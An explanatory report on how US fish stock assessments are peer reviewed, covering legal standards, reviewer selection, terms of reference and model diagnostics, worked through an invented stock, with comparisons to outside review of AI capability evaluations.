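# External peer review of quantitative models: how fish stock assessments are reviewed and what carries over to AI capability evaluation

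## What a stock assessment and a capability evaluation are, and why outsiders review them

A stock assessment is a statistical analysis that estimates the size, trend and sustainable catch of a fish population from catch, survey and biological data. Fishery managers use it to decide how much fishing to allow. In the United States, if an assessment relies on new methods or data, outside experts usually review it first. These experts neither built the model nor work for the body that did, and they report on whether managers can use the assessment. A capability evaluation is a quantitative test of what an AI model can do. Its result can determine whether a company releases the model and with which safeguards. As with stock assessments, the people who produce the result have a stake in it.

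US practice rests on Section 301(a)(2) of the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, which requires managers to base their measures on the "best scientific information available". The Act also requires the Secretary of Commerce to issue guidelines on its standards, though these guidelines lack the force of law, as the Federal Register notice *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions* points out. The current guidelines, in eCFR's *National Standard 2* (2023), list peer review among the criteria for judging scientific information, alongside relevance, objectivity, transparency and timeliness. The word "available" means that managers may not put off a mandatory decision because the data are thin or a better study is on its way.

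### From catch records to a catch limit

The National Academies define a stock as all the fish of one species that live in a particular area at a particular time, although managers often set its boundary at a political border. *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (National Research Council, 1998) explained that scientists usually have to catch fish to count them, because seawater blocks light and sonar is too crude for general use. Analysts can't count a stock directly, so they work from three kinds of evidence. Catch records show how much the fleet has removed. Surveys, in which a research vessel fishes the same way each year, show whether the stock is growing or shrinking. Biological samples give the ages, growth and maturity of the fish.

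A typical model follows each age group through time:

$$N_{a+1,\,t+1} = N_{a,t}\; e^{-(M + F_{a,t})}$$

Here $N_{a,t}$ is the number of fish of age $a$ in year $t$, $F$ is fishing mortality (the rate at which fishing kills them) and $M$ is natural mortality (the rate at which they die from all other causes). New young fish enter the youngest age class each year. The analyst's software tries values for the unknown quantities, calculates the catches and survey results that such a population would have produced, and adjusts the values until these match the records as closely as possible. For example, if the fleet takes 2,000 tonnes a year and the survey results barely change, the stock must be large, but if they halve, it was probably small.

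Take an invented stock, Gray Bank sole. Government scientists assess it and estimate that the sea holds 10,000 tonnes of sole large enough for the nets to catch. They put natural mortality at 0.2, and they also put at 0.2 the fishing mortality above which the stock could no longer sustain its largest long-term catch. Applying that maximum rate to the estimated stock gives the overfishing limit, the annual catch above which fishers are overfishing it. Ignoring growth during the year:

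$$\text{OFL} = B \cdot \frac{F}{F+M}\left(1-e^{-(F+M)}\right) = 10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.33 \approx 1{,}650 \text{ tonnes}$$

About a third of the fish die in the year, and fishing accounts for half of those deaths.

The assessment now goes to a review panel of outside scientists, some of whom may come through the Center for Independent Experts, which supplies the government with reviewers. The panel uses written questions, called terms of reference, to examine the data, the model and the conclusions. It has no say in how much fish may be caught. The eCFR guidelines forbid asking reviewers how cautious managers should be or asking them to formally recommend fishing levels.

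That recommendation comes from the Scientific and Statistical Committee (SSC), a standing group of scientists that advises the regional fishery management council. The SSC decides whether the assessment meets the legal standard. It can disagree with the panel but must publish its reasons if it does. It then recommends the acceptable biological catch, which is the overfishing limit reduced to allow for scientific uncertainty. The size of the reduction depends partly on science and partly on policy. Under the guidelines compiled in NOAA Fisheries' *50 CFR 600.305* (2018), the council chooses how much risk to accept, and it can do this by setting an acceptable probability of overfishing, which may not exceed 50 percent. According to the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019), the Mid-Atlantic council does this when it has a good enough assessment, applying its accepted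 probability to the whole range of plausible overfishing limits.

Suppose that the Gray Bank council accepts a 40 percent chance of overfishing, and that the SSC treats the overfishing limit as lognormally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The 40th percentile of that distribution lies 0.253 standard deviations below the middle, so the acceptable biological catch is

$$1{,}650 \times e^{-0.253 \times 0.5} \approx 1{,}450 \text{ tonnes.}$$

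If the SSC had judged the assessment twice as uncertain, the figure would have been about 1,280 tonnes. The boats would have lost 170 tonnes because of a scientific judgement about how far to trust the model, with no change in the council's policy.

The council makes the last substantive choice when it sets the annual catch limit, which may not exceed the acceptable biological catch. The Gray Bank council picks 1,400 tonnes to leave a margin, because some landings reports arrive late. The federal government then turns the limit into a rule. In April 2026, for instance, the National Marine Fisheries Service (2026), the Commerce Department agency also known as NOAA Fisheries, proposed raising the limit for bottomfish in Guam from 31,000 to 34,500 pounds.

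Bottomfish in American Samoa went through most of these steps in 2026. A review panel concluded that the stocks were neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing, according to Samoa News' *WestPac to review American Samoa bottom fish science, Johnston Atoll fishing effects* (2026). In June the SSC endorsed the assessment as the best scientific information available, as Samoa News' *WestPac Science & Statistical Committee's research priorities and climate resilience efforts* (2026) recorded. The acceptable biological catch for 2027 to 2030 was on the SSC's agenda in September, with a council meeting the week after, in Samoa News' *Western Pacific scientists to review fishing rules and bottomfish catch* (2026). This assessment was an update, meaning that the scientists fed newer data into methods that had already passed review. A benchmark assessment, which is new or changes the methods or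 data, gets the fullest scrutiny. (The name has nothing to do with AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items on which AI models are scored.)

### Why competent analysts get different answers

Every number in the Gray Bank example depends on the first one, the 10,000 tonnes, and another team could have reached a different figure without making a mistake. The National Research Council demonstrated this in a 1996 experiment for its report on assessment methods. A committee simulated five fish populations on a computer, so it knew the true number of fish in each. It generated 30 years of catch and survey data from each population and sent the data to experienced analysts, most of them from the National Marine Fisheries Service. The committee withheld some information, including the natural mortality rate, and built in some of the problems found in real data, such as errors in reading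 the ages of fish, fishing boats that grew more efficient over time and, in one data set, 30 percent underreporting of catch.

For the first population, the analysts who used only the survey as their index of abundance estimated the final stock at anywhere from 58 percent below its true size to 94 percent above it. The highest estimate was more than four times the lowest. True natural mortality averaged 0.225, but the team with the lowest estimate had assumed 0.15 and the analyst with the highest had assumed 0.251.

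That one assumption did not account for all of the error. When the committee revealed the true average and asked for new runs, the analyst with the highest estimate was still 67 percent too high. Across all five populations, 10 of his 15 key results improved, which is hard to distinguish from chance. He also tried to estimate natural mortality from the data for the first population and got 0.28, which was further from the truth than his original guess. He had wrongly assumed that the survey caught old fish as readily as middle-aged ones, and the model could not separate old fish that had died from old fish that the survey had missed.

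Other choices mattered too. In the third population, a new survey vessel took over after 15 years and caught fish twice as efficiently as the old one. The analysts knew the vessel had changed but not what effect this had. One model that treated the survey as a single series overestimated the final stock by 78 percent. With the series split at the change of vessel, the same model still overestimated it by 46 percent.

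These figures probably overstate the errors in real assessments. The analysts had less than two months, knew nothing about the species and could not talk to fishers or to each other as they normally would. Each population was also a single random draw. Still, the National Research Council attributed the large errors mainly to poor data and the analysts' incomplete knowledge of the true situation, and thought mistakes were an unlikely cause. No method consistently performed best, and the committee recommended running several models on the same data.

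Suppose a second team assessing Gray Bank notices that the survey vessel changed, splits the series and estimates 7,500 tonnes of sole instead of 10,000. Its overfishing limit is about 1,240 tonnes, well below the first assessment's acceptable biological catch of 1,450 tonnes, which was supposed to include a safety margin. The margin failed because it was based only on the uncertainty within one model. The National Research Council noted that the usual estimates of precision are calculated as if the model's structure were correct, and therefore tend to be too narrow. An outsider who asks about the vessel can do more to protect the sole than a careful calculation of the 40th percentile.

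### What outside reviewers can settle

The National Research Council concluded that the government should keep doing its own assessments, since its scientists know the fish and the fishery best, but that independent experts should review the methods in depth about every five to ten years. It hoped these reviews would improve the assessments and build trust in them, because fishers, managers and environmental groups were disputing the results.

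A second committee of the Council examined one of those disputes in the same year. New England had tightened its rules on cod, haddock and yellowtail flounder, and critics called the new rules too severe. For the National Research Council's *Review of Northeast Fishery Stock Assessments* (1998), a consultant reran the government's models for five stocks and reproduced the results. The consultant then used another version of the program, common in Canada, and got population numbers that differed on average by less than 3 percent. This is good evidence that the government's calculations were correct. It is much weaker evidence about the assumptions, since both programs used the same general method and the same data summaries, and the committee lacked the resources to go back to the raw data. The committee was more critical of the assumptions. It thought the government's forecasts understated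 the uncertainty, partly because they treated natural mortality as known and the recorded ages of the catch as free of error.

The committee nevertheless found the assessments good enough to base management on, and found no scientific basis for the charge that the rules were stricter than the biology required. It also asked for more independent scientists in the region's existing review process, at competitive pay if necessary. It concluded that the science was "not the real source of contention". At a public hearing, many speakers had talked about lost livelihoods and about having no part in the decisions. A review that establishes whether the cod estimate is sound does not settle who should bear the losses from catching fewer cod.

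Review of a stock assessment differs from peer review at an academic journal. A journal referee typically reads a finished manuscript, judges whether it is new and sound, and can recommend that the editor reject it, and little else changes if the editor does. A council has to set a catch limit even if the assessment is poor, so if a panel rejects a model, someone must still find a simpler basis for advice. The schedule also limits the evidence, because the eCFR guidelines call for a cut-off date after which new information waits for the next assessment.

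A panel reviews only one model of one stock, and examines it more closely than a journal would. It may ask the analysts to change an assumption and show what happens, which few journal referees do. Originality does not matter. An unoriginal model that has worked for ten years may be what the council needs, and the guidelines say that complexity should not define a model's value. At the end the panel has to say whether the assessment is good enough for its purpose, not whether it is true. An assessment can have serious flaws and still be the best information available.

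### Capability evaluations in the same terms

An AI capability evaluation also turns limited evidence into a number that someone has to act on. The evaluator chooses tasks that represent the ability being tested, such as breaking into computer networks. The evaluator then uses prompting, tools or training to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. The evaluator scores the model's attempts and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply further safeguards. Someone then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or test it further.

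Each of these points requires judgement, much as in a stock assessment. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once its model can break into 20 of 40 practice networks. One team gives the model a plain prompt and a single attempt at each network, and it breaks into 13. Another team gives it better software tools and several attempts, and it breaks into 24. Both teams counted correctly, but only the second result would require the extra safeguards. Careful scoring also can't establish how well results on the practice networks predict what the model could do against real ones.

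The comparison has limits. A poor stock assessment can overestimate or underestimate the stock, but weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, an error that mostly suits a developer in a hurry. An evaluator with access to the model can rerun the test, while stock assessors can't go back and survey last year's fish again. US fisheries law divides the work among analysts, the SSC and the council, whereas one AI company may choose the tasks, run the tests, set the threshold and make the decision.

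Outsiders have already reviewed some AI evaluations, but with less access than most stock assessment reviewers have. A fisheries panel can normally study the data and ask for another run of the model. AI developers usually keep their models proprietary and often withhold the test items, sometimes with good reason, because a model that has trained on the answers will get a score that means little. Under what conditions can the same kind of review work when reviewers may be unable to study the data or ask for another run?

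## Setting the questions and choosing the reviewers

Before a review starts, whoever commissions it chooses the reviewers, sets the questions they must answer, and decides how long the review will last and whether the reviewers will meet the analysts. These choices largely determine whether reviewers can study the data or ask for another run of the model. In US fisheries, the agency that carries out most of the assessments helps make many of these choices, though the federal guidelines on peer review put some limits on its influence.

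### How much review an assessment needs

*Patterns and Practices in Fisheries Assessment Peer Review Systems* (Brown, Shivlani and colleagues, 2020) compares how fisheries bodies around the world review their assessments. It distinguishes desk reviews, in which each reviewer reads the assessment at home and writes a separate report, from panel reviews, in which the reviewers meet to discuss it.

SEDAR (Southeast Data, Assessment, and Review), which organizes reviews for the South Atlantic, the Gulf and the Caribbean, uses desk reviews, review workshops and a hybrid of the two. SEDAR's *Review Components* (2026) describes the desk review as the quickest option, with no public meetings. The hybrid adds one webinar, where the reviewers can question the analysts before starting their review. In a review workshop, the panel meets in person for a week and can ask the analysts for more information.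 If necessary, the analysts then write an addendum to their assessment.

Suppose a reviewer of the Gray Bank sole assessment suspects that a change of survey vessel has distorted the results. A desk reviewer can only recommend splitting the survey series, but a workshop panel can ask for the split and learn the next day that the estimate has fallen from 10,000 tonnes to 7,500. The workshop also costs more. As Brown and colleagues note, a thorough review can't also be quick and cheap.

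The usual way to save money is to review updates less closely than benchmark assessments. The federal guidelines in the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; National Standard 2-Scientific Information* (2013) allow this because they base the level of review on how new and complex the science is, how much review it has already had and how important it is to the decision.

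New England and the Mid-Atlantic turned this principle into a detailed scheme. The region's science agencies and fishery managers coordinate their work through a joint body, and the Northeast Region Coordinating Council's *Description of New England and Mid-Atlantic Region Stock Assessment Process* (2022) sorts routine assessments into three levels:

| Level | Typical changes since the last accepted assessment | Review |
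|---|---|---|
| 1, direct delivery | New years of data, corrections of minor errors | Internal check, then straight to the council's SSC |
| 2, expedited | Recalibrated catch figures, a new way of calculating reference points, any change in stock status | One to two hours before a panel of SSC members, plus outside experts if wanted |
| 3, enhanced | A new interpretation of a survey, a different natural mortality rate | Half a day to a day, sometimes more, before the same kind of panel |

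Larger changes, such as redrawing the boundaries of a stock, go to a separate research track with a full external review.

Suppose the region has 14 assessments to assign to review levels in one round, and sends three to direct delivery, six to expedited review and five to enhanced review. At the review lengths in the table, those 11 reviews would take a panel three to seven working days. Enhanced review for all 14 assessments would take seven to 14 working days.

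The lead analyst proposes the level of review, and a four-member Assessment Oversight Panel confirms or changes it. Three of the members chair outside scientific committees. The fourth, who chairs the panel, is the head of the population dynamics branch at the government's science center, or that person's stand-in. NOAA Fisheries' *Management Track Stock Assessments* describes the panel as external experts, which is therefore only partly right.

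A weakness of the scheme is that the level of review depends mostly on what the analysts have changed. If the Gray Bank team notices the new survey vessel and splits the series, it has reinterpreted a survey and needs an enhanced review. If the team never notices and adds another year of data, the assessment goes out by direct delivery, so the mistake gets less scrutiny than the correction would have. The rule about stock status helps a little, since an update that moves a stock into or out of the overfished category must go before a panel even if the method has stayed the same. But an old error that keeps producing the same reassuring status will not trigger a review.

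Alaska has a safeguard against this. The region aims to have independent experts review every assessment once every five years, whether or not anything has changed (National Marine Fisheries Service, *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; National Standard 2—Scientific Information; Regional Peer Review Processes*, 2016).

The Northeast has since moved away from its levels. The Northeast Region Coordinating Council's *Assessment Working Group* (2025) recommended abolishing both the levels and the oversight panel. The working group said the levels existed mainly to ration reviewers' time when the region was reviewing many assessments a year. Staff and resources had shrunk, so assessments would be fewer and further apart, and after a long gap nearly every one would contain enough changes to need a review. The working group also found the paperwork excessive, because analysts had to plan simpler versions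 of their assessments in case they got a lower level. People had also come to treat the level as a mark of an assessment's quality, although it only determined the length of the review.

By January 2026 the Coordinating Council had agreed to keep the oversight panel paused, according to the Northeast Region Coordinating Council's *2026 Winter Intersessional NRCC Meeting Summary* (2026). The schedule for the year gave two days in June to herring and Georges Bank haddock, and two days in September to American plaice and Gulf of Maine haddock. That is about a day for each assessment, the upper end of the old enhanced review. A fifth assessment, of longfin squid, went out by direct delivery. Another nine stocks would get only a data update, which involves no new run of the assessment model and no peer review. A sorting scheme is unnecessary for someone with four models to review but probably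 necessary for someone with 40, who would also do well to add Alaska's fixed interval.

### Writing the terms of reference

Under the federal guidelines, the terms of reference must be settled before anyone chooses the reviewers, so that the reviewers have the right skills for the questions. The terms must not change during the review. They should contain specific technical questions and require the reviewers to make sure the assessment identifies its uncertainties. They should also allow a broad evaluation and recommendations about missing data and future research. They may not include requests for policy advice or a catch limit.

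The assessing agency usually helps write the questions. In the Northeast, the government's science center drafts the terms of reference in consultation with the Coordinating Council, which approves them. In Alaska and the Southeast, the regional science center sets them with the fishery councils. Public debate can act as a check. In April 2026, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Sacramento River Fall Chinook Fishery Revised Spawner Abundance at Maximum Sustainable Yield* (2026) put draft terms for a salmon review on the council's agenda, along with advisory bodies' reports and public comments. The council could adopt the terms or ask for changes.

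For routine assessments, the Northeast uses six generic terms of reference. These set the analysts' tasks, and the panel judges how well the analysts did them. Small differences in wording can determine what the panel gets to see.

*Catch.* The analysts must estimate catch "from all sources including landings and discards". Discards are fish that the crew throws back, often dead. If the Gray Bank boats land 1,400 tonnes of sole and throw 200 tonnes of dead sole overboard, analysts asked only to "update the landings" would leave out an eighth of the fish the boats killed. Because the wording covers "all sources", a reviewer can also ask about unreported catch, which is harder to estimate and more likely to be overlooked.

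*Surveys and other indices.* The analysts must evaluate the indices "used in the assessment", including measures of abundance, state surveys and data on age and length. This wording covers the change of survey vessel, whereas an instruction to add the latest survey results would not. But "used" is rather narrow, so analysts who left out a survey that shows the stock shrinking could argue that the question does not apply to it. SEDAR's June 2026 terms for a review of Caribbean assessment methods make this argument harder (SEDAR, 2026). The first question for reviewers is about the analysts' decisions about the data, which would include a decision to leave out a survey.

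*The model and its results.* The analysts estimate fishing mortality, the number of young fish entering the stock, total biomass and spawning biomass, with the uncertainty of each. If possible, they compare the results with earlier assessments to see whether past estimates have shifted systematically as new data arrived. They use "the approved assessment method" throughout, so a reviewer who thinks a different kind of model would suit the stock better can say so, but this term does not entitle the reviewer to see one.

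The same term requires bridge runs, in which the analysts start from the last accepted model and make one change at a time. Suppose the Gray Bank estimate was 10,000 tonnes in the last assessment and is 7,500 tonnes in the new one. The bridge runs might show that the new data alone would have lowered it to 9,700 tonnes and that splitting the survey series lowered it by the remaining 2,200 tonnes. The panel would then know to focus on the vessel. Without the bridge runs, it would know only that the estimate had fallen by a quarter. The analysts must also prepare a backup method in case the panel rejects the model.

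*Reference points and stock status.* Reference points are the values used to judge a stock, such as the maximum fishing mortality of 0.2 for Gray Bank sole. How far the analysts may "re-estimate or update" them depends on the level of the review. If the terms covered only the stock's status against the existing reference points, a panel could confirm that fishing mortality was below 0.2 without checking whether 0.2 was still the right maximum.

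The analysts make short-term projections "when appropriate". The working group warned that projections quickly lose accuracy, especially after three years, mainly because nobody knows how many young fish will join the stock. Its proposed schedule for 2026 still included five-year projections for pollock, based on a model from 2024. If a panel is asked only whether the analysts calculated such a projection correctly, it could answer yes and leave the council too confident in the fifth-year figures.

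The analysts must respond to comments from the "most recent" review, but nobody has to answer an older recommendation that the last panel did not repeat.

A method can also go unreviewed because no question covers it. In 2025 the working group wanted a panel to examine two models of longfin squid: a complex one with monthly steps and a simpler one with half-yearly steps that needs less data. The group considered telling the panel to review both properly, but decided to rewrite the relevant term of reference. The new version says that managers could use the alternative if the main model fails this review or a later one, or if data or resources are too limited to run the main model. The panel would then know that managers might use the alternative it was reviewing.

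The same problem can arise with AI. In the example of the 40 practice networks, the developer could ask reviewers only whether the first team counted its 13 break-ins correctly, and they would say yes. That question leaves out elicitation, and a difference in elicitation is why the second team got 24. Developers such as OpenAI have restricted the scope of outside reviews, so a reader of such a review should check what the reviewers were asked before reading their verdict.

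### How the Center for Independent Experts chooses reviewers

The federal guidelines ask for reviewers with relevant expertise, a balance of viewpoints and no conflicts of interest. Reviewers may not review work they helped produce, and they should be more independent when the science is more novel or controversial. They should also rotate so that the same person does not keep reviewing the same assessment, though the guidelines accept that this may be impossible in a small field. The public must have at least 14 days' notice of panel meetings, be able to attend them, and be able to read the reports and the reviewers' names and affiliations.

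The guidelines define a conflict of interest as any financial or other interest that could significantly impair a reviewer's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. Investments, employers, consulting work, grants and contracts can all count, including those of people who share the reviewer's finances. The disclosure form from NOAA (2021), the Fisheries Service's parent agency, extends this to organizations that the reviewer serves as an officer, director or trustee. A scientist on the board of a non-profit association of Gray Bank fishers would have to declare that position even if it was unpaid. The form is for reviewers from outside the government, since federal employees follow federal ethics rules. The guidelines bar reviewers who have conflicts, with one exception. If a review needs very specialized knowledge and no qualified person is free of conflicts, the agency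 may appoint someone who has one, but it must disclose the conflict promptly and publicly.

For influential or disputed science, the Fisheries Service often leaves the choice of reviewers to the Center for Independent Experts, which dates from 1998. The Service pays for the Center, but a contractor runs it as an independent program. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *CIE Peer Reviews* describes the procedure. The Service's Office of Science and Technology receives a request for a review, with the terms of reference and a description of the expertise required. The Center then selects the reviewers itself, often from outside the United States. Each reviewer writes a separate report, and the Center's technical team checks it. The office confirms that the report answers every term of reference, as the contract requires, and publishes it.

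Brown and colleagues describe the Center's conflict rules as strict, covering money, employment, past advocacy and even the appearance of a conflict. Reviewers receive an honorarium, which gives outside experts a reason to do a demanding job that does little for an academic career. The payments also limit how many reviews the agency can afford.

This arrangement prevents the agency from picking reviewers it expects to be friendly, but the agency can still ask easy questions or send the Center only the assessments it feels confident about, because it makes those decisions before the Center's work begins. Alaska's five-year goal reduces the agency's discretion over which assessments to send.

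The Center was still in use in 2026. The National Marine Fisheries Service announced a Center review of the Alaska sablefish assessment for June 16 to 18, and according to SEDAR's description of its reviews, updated in May, all three formats use the Center's reviewers. Its funding is less clear. The Northeast's January 2026 meeting summary gives no figure for the Center, but records that the Secretary of Commerce would probably be involved in reviewing any contracts and that nobody knew how long approval would take. The Center depends on a federal contract, so such delays could affect it. The law that funded NOAA for 2026, at close to its 2024 level, took effect in January, but the 2025 government shutdown had already delayed reviews. SEDAR moved its workshop on South Atlantic red snapper from September to December 2026.

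Most routine reviews in the Northeast do not use the Center. The fishery councils or the interstate commission nominate outside reviewers, and a group of staff from the region's agencies confirms them. That group includes staff from the science center whose work is under review. The region has tried to find more candidates. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Northeast Region Coordinating Council Seeks Peer Reviewers* (2026) invited any qualified independent expert to apply, with no closing date.

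An organization without a body like the Center could copy the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which reviews the science behind endangered species decisions. Under the guidance in its *Updated Scientific Peer Review Guidance Ensures Rigor, Transparency, Consistency* (2016), an office other than the one that wrote the document chooses the reviewers, and the agency posts their conflict-of-interest forms online. For highly complex or controversial decisions, the agency hires a contractor to choose the reviewers. Moving the choice to another office is cheaper than creating an independent center, but both offices still answer to the same leadership.

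### How other systems do it

Few of the systems Brown and colleagues compared keep reviewers this independent. The table shows each system's usual arrangements as of 2017 and 2018.

| System | Who picks the reviewers | External? Paid? | Consensus | Public access | Reviews per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Southeast (SEDAR) | The Center for Independent Experts for external reviewers, the cooperating bodies for internal ones | About half the panels are external; only the Center's reviewers get extra pay | Expected, but external reviewers may differ | Open meetings, with public comment | 14–20 |
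| Canada | The science advisory secretariat | Both; external reviewers get paid | Required, sometimes with a minority report | Reviewers by invitation; published documents | 60–80 questions |
| Australia | The author of the assessment | Internal; members get a sitting fee | Not required | Closed, but recorded | 7–10 |
| New Zealand | The fisheries ministry | Working groups of experts and stakeholders; external experts get an honorarium | Sought, but the chair can decide | Stakeholders take part; early papers are confidential | Over 15, plus 3–5 by independent panels |
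| ICES (Northeast Atlantic) | Its advisory committee | From within ICES but another region or discipline; expenses only | Joint report, with individual opinions allowed | Observers need approval | 11–15 |
| CCAMLR (Antarctic) | Member states, through their representatives | Internal; no extra pay | A priority, but members can withhold it | Published meeting reports | 2–6 |
| ICCAT (Atlantic tuna) | Member states' scientists review one another's work | Internal; no extra pay | Required | Closed, except to registered observers who pay a fee | 3–6 stocks |

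The last column is only a rough guide because Canada counts questions and ICCAT counts stocks. The comparison comes mostly from people who work in these systems. The organizers invited representatives of each system to a symposium and followed up with a questionnaire. Two of the paper's authors worked for the contractor that runs the Center for Independent Experts. The paper is a good source on what the rules are, but it did not test which rules find more errors.

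Australia's federal fisheries have what looks like the weakest arrangement, because the author of an assessment chooses the reviewers. They come from a standing group of scientists, managers, industry representatives and others, and Brown and colleagues call this internal review at best. Other rules partly compensate. The chair must be independent of the fishery, and at the start of each meeting, any member with a conflict of interest leaves the room while the group decides whether that member may be present for the discussion. For contentious assessments, Australia also commissions one to three desk reviews a year from people with no ties to the government agencies or the fishery.

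New Zealand lets people with a stake in the fishery join its working groups, but it also requires every analyst, whoever the reviewers are, to give the ministry the raw data and analytical code. Stock assessment reports often include the files that control the model as well. The US guidelines are less definite and call for documentation detailed enough for others to reproduce the analysis. The difference could be important at Gray Bank. A written report might mention only a spring survey covering 30 years, while the raw data would probably name the vessel for each tow, so a reviewer could find the change without being told about it. New Zealand's rule does not make everything public, but it means the ministry can check the work itself or have someone else check it.

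ICES, the intergovernmental body that advises on catches in the Northeast Atlantic, draws its reviewers from its own network but requires them to come from another region or discipline. For a benchmark assessment, they take part in the whole five- to seven-month process, including developing the method. They can object to a bad choice before the analysts build a model on it, and by the end they know the data well. But they are also reviewing decisions they helped make, which the US guidelines forbid.

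At ICCAT, which manages tuna in the Atlantic, national scientists assess the stocks together, and the members who don't run the model review the work of those who do. Because their technical skills vary widely, ICCAT began paying for outside reviews, at least one a year. The chair of the group under review, the chair of the science committee and a member of the secretariat pick the reviewers. The committee has to consider the reviewers' recommendations but need not follow them. The best-qualified reviewers tend to come from rich countries, and poorer members can suspect them of bias.

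### Outsiders and people who know the fishery

The main argument for independent outsiders is that colleagues tend to share assumptions. A scientist who has used a natural mortality rate of 0.2 for her whole career is unlikely to question it in someone else's model. Outsiders may also be more convincing to people who distrust the agency, as many New England fishers did in the 1990s. The Fisheries Service says its own program, the Center for Independent Experts, has increased stakeholders' trust, but it offers no survey or other measurement to support this.

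The argument against relying only on outside reviewers is that they may understand the method but not the particular fish stock. Brown and colleagues warned that an external panel can get the technical points right and still miss local details of the data that affect the result. Fishers may then dismiss the panel's conclusions, sometimes with reason. Strict conflict-of-interest rules also shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers, because many of the most skilled assessment scientists work for fisheries agencies and others work for the industry. The Ecological Society of America's *Position Statement on Scientific Peer Review* says that the first priority should be finding the most competent scientists, and that exclusions for conflicts of interest should take account of that priority.

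The stronger argument depends partly on which kind of error is likely. An outsider is well placed to notice that a model treats natural mortality as known when it isn't. Someone who works on Gray Bank is more likely to know that the boats changed their nets in 2015 or that one port's landings records are unreliable. A mixed panel can catch both kinds of error, and US regions often use mixed panels. SEDAR's workshop panels combine the Center's experts with people appointed by the fishery councils and their partners. In the Northeast's older system, a member of a council's SSC usually chaired a panel of the Center's experts. Having a member in the chair also helped the SSC understand the panel's report.

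Reviewers with a financial stake are a harder case. If the Gray Bank boats would lose 170 tonnes of catch because of a finding about uncertainty, their representative has a reason to argue against it. New Zealand accepts this risk in its working groups and relies on the chair to contain it. The chair must keep the likely effect on catches from influencing the science. If the group can't agree, the chair can settle the conclusions alone or refer a difficult dispute upward. Members hear the evidence and can challenge it, which may make them more willing to accept the result. But this arrangement needs an unusually capable chair, and Brown and colleagues note that the ministry itself considers the role very demanding. For work that is novel or contentious, or where industry or the agency has a strong conflict of interest, New Zealand uses a fully independent panel instead.

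A commissioner who can't count on finding such a chair can separate giving evidence from judging it. Fishers can supply what they know without having a say in the verdict, and the federal guidelines tell agencies to seek out such knowledge where it is relevant. It is hard to get that knowledge early enough. The Northeast tried to do so through its oversight panel's meetings, but the working group concluded that they had not brought in the input or engagement the region wanted. The Pacific council commissioned an outside evaluation of its own process, *Evaluation of the Pacific Fishery Management Council Stock Assessment Review Process* (Remington, Kilarski and colleagues, 2026), and discussed it in June 2026. In its guidance from that meeting, the council asked for workshops before each assessment to concentrate more on what stakeholders know, including how the fleet operates and how they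 interpret its data (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026). It also asked for a plan to show stakeholders the finished assessment before the review panel meets. If a skipper mentions the new survey vessel at a spring workshop, the analysts can split the series and bring both versions to the review. There may be no time for another run if they first hear about it in the public comment period on the panel's last afternoon.

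## Testing the model

A review panel cannot count the fish, so it tests an assessment indirectly. It can check whether the software found the best answer, whether the model matches the data, whether the results hold when data or assumptions change, and whether the model can predict anything. Carvalho, Winker and colleagues (2021), in *A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments*, arrange the tests in a flow chart that runs from convergence through fit and consistency to prediction, with a separate path to follow whenever a test fails. Analysts run most of the tests before the meeting, and the panel reads the results and asks for whatever is missing.

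### Data, convergence and fit

A reviewer examines the data before the model. They plot the catches, surveys and biological samples with their margins of error, compare surveys of the same stock and look at the individual tows behind each average. Surveys that disagree widely are a bad sign, as are averages that depend on one or two tows.

In 2025, three surveys of the Southern Flank of Georges Bank, off New England, produced very different estimates of the scallops there. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Atlantic Sea Scallop OFLs and ABCs for FY 2026 and FY 2027* (2025) reports 3,146 tonnes from a dredge, 7,439 from a towed camera and 15,999 from a camera lowered to the seabed. The last estimate had a standard error of 11,759 tonnes, a sign that it might be unreliable. In one small square, the lowered camera had found 97 scallops per square metre and the dredge had found 0.04.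 A simple average would have applied that patch's high density to the whole area. The council's scallop team calculated the patch and its surroundings separately, and the estimate came to about 5,000 tonnes.

Data checks do not reveal errors that affect every record alike. If all the Gray Bank skippers underreport their catch by a tenth, the series will look clean.

Analysts next check whether the software found the values that best match the data. The software measures the mismatch as a score, and the slope should be close to zero where the score is lowest. Carvalho and colleagues suggest a slope of 0.0001 or less, though they have seen sound models stop with a larger one. The score should also rise in every direction from the stopping point, which analysts check with a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Other bad signs are a parameter stuck at the limit the analyst set for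 it, or two parameters so closely correlated (above 0.95, say) that analysts can't estimate them separately from the data.

A model can pass all these checks even if the fitting stopped at estimates that are better than any nearby but not the best overall. Analysts therefore refit it from varied starting values, which they call jittering. Suppose the Gray Bank team refits its model 50 times. Forty-six runs return to 10,000 tonnes of sole with a score of 812, but four reach 8,200 tonnes with a score of 808. A lower score means a better fit, so the original estimate was not the model's best. Even if all 50 runs had agreed, a better fit could still have existed elsewhere. Convergence also doesn't test the model's assumptions, so a model with the wrong natural mortality rate can converge perfectly.

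*CASA Modeling* (Chang and Hart 2025) reports slopes below 0.00002 and a sound Hessian for all three regional models in the Atlantic sea scallop assessment that went to review in April 2025. It does not mention restarts.

Reviewers then look at the residuals, the differences between the observations and the model's estimates of them. Residuals should be no larger than the measurement error implies, and they should scatter randomly above and below zero. The runs test checks the scatter by counting runs, which are unbroken sequences of residuals with the same sign. For example, the last 16 Gray Bank surveys include eight from the old vessel followed by eight from the new one. If the model treats them as one series, the residuals might all be negative for the first eight years and positive for the next eight, which makes two runs. Eight negative and eight positive residuals in random order would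 form nine runs on average, and would form only two about once in 6,400 tries. The panel can't conclude from the test alone that the change of vessel caused the pattern, but it can see which year to ask about.

Analysts also report the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of the residuals. Carvalho and colleagues treat an error of 0.3 or less as reasonably precise for an abundance series, but warn against choosing a model on this number alone. If the model closely matches a survey that the analysts assumed was very noisy, either they overstated the noise or the model is fitting the noise.

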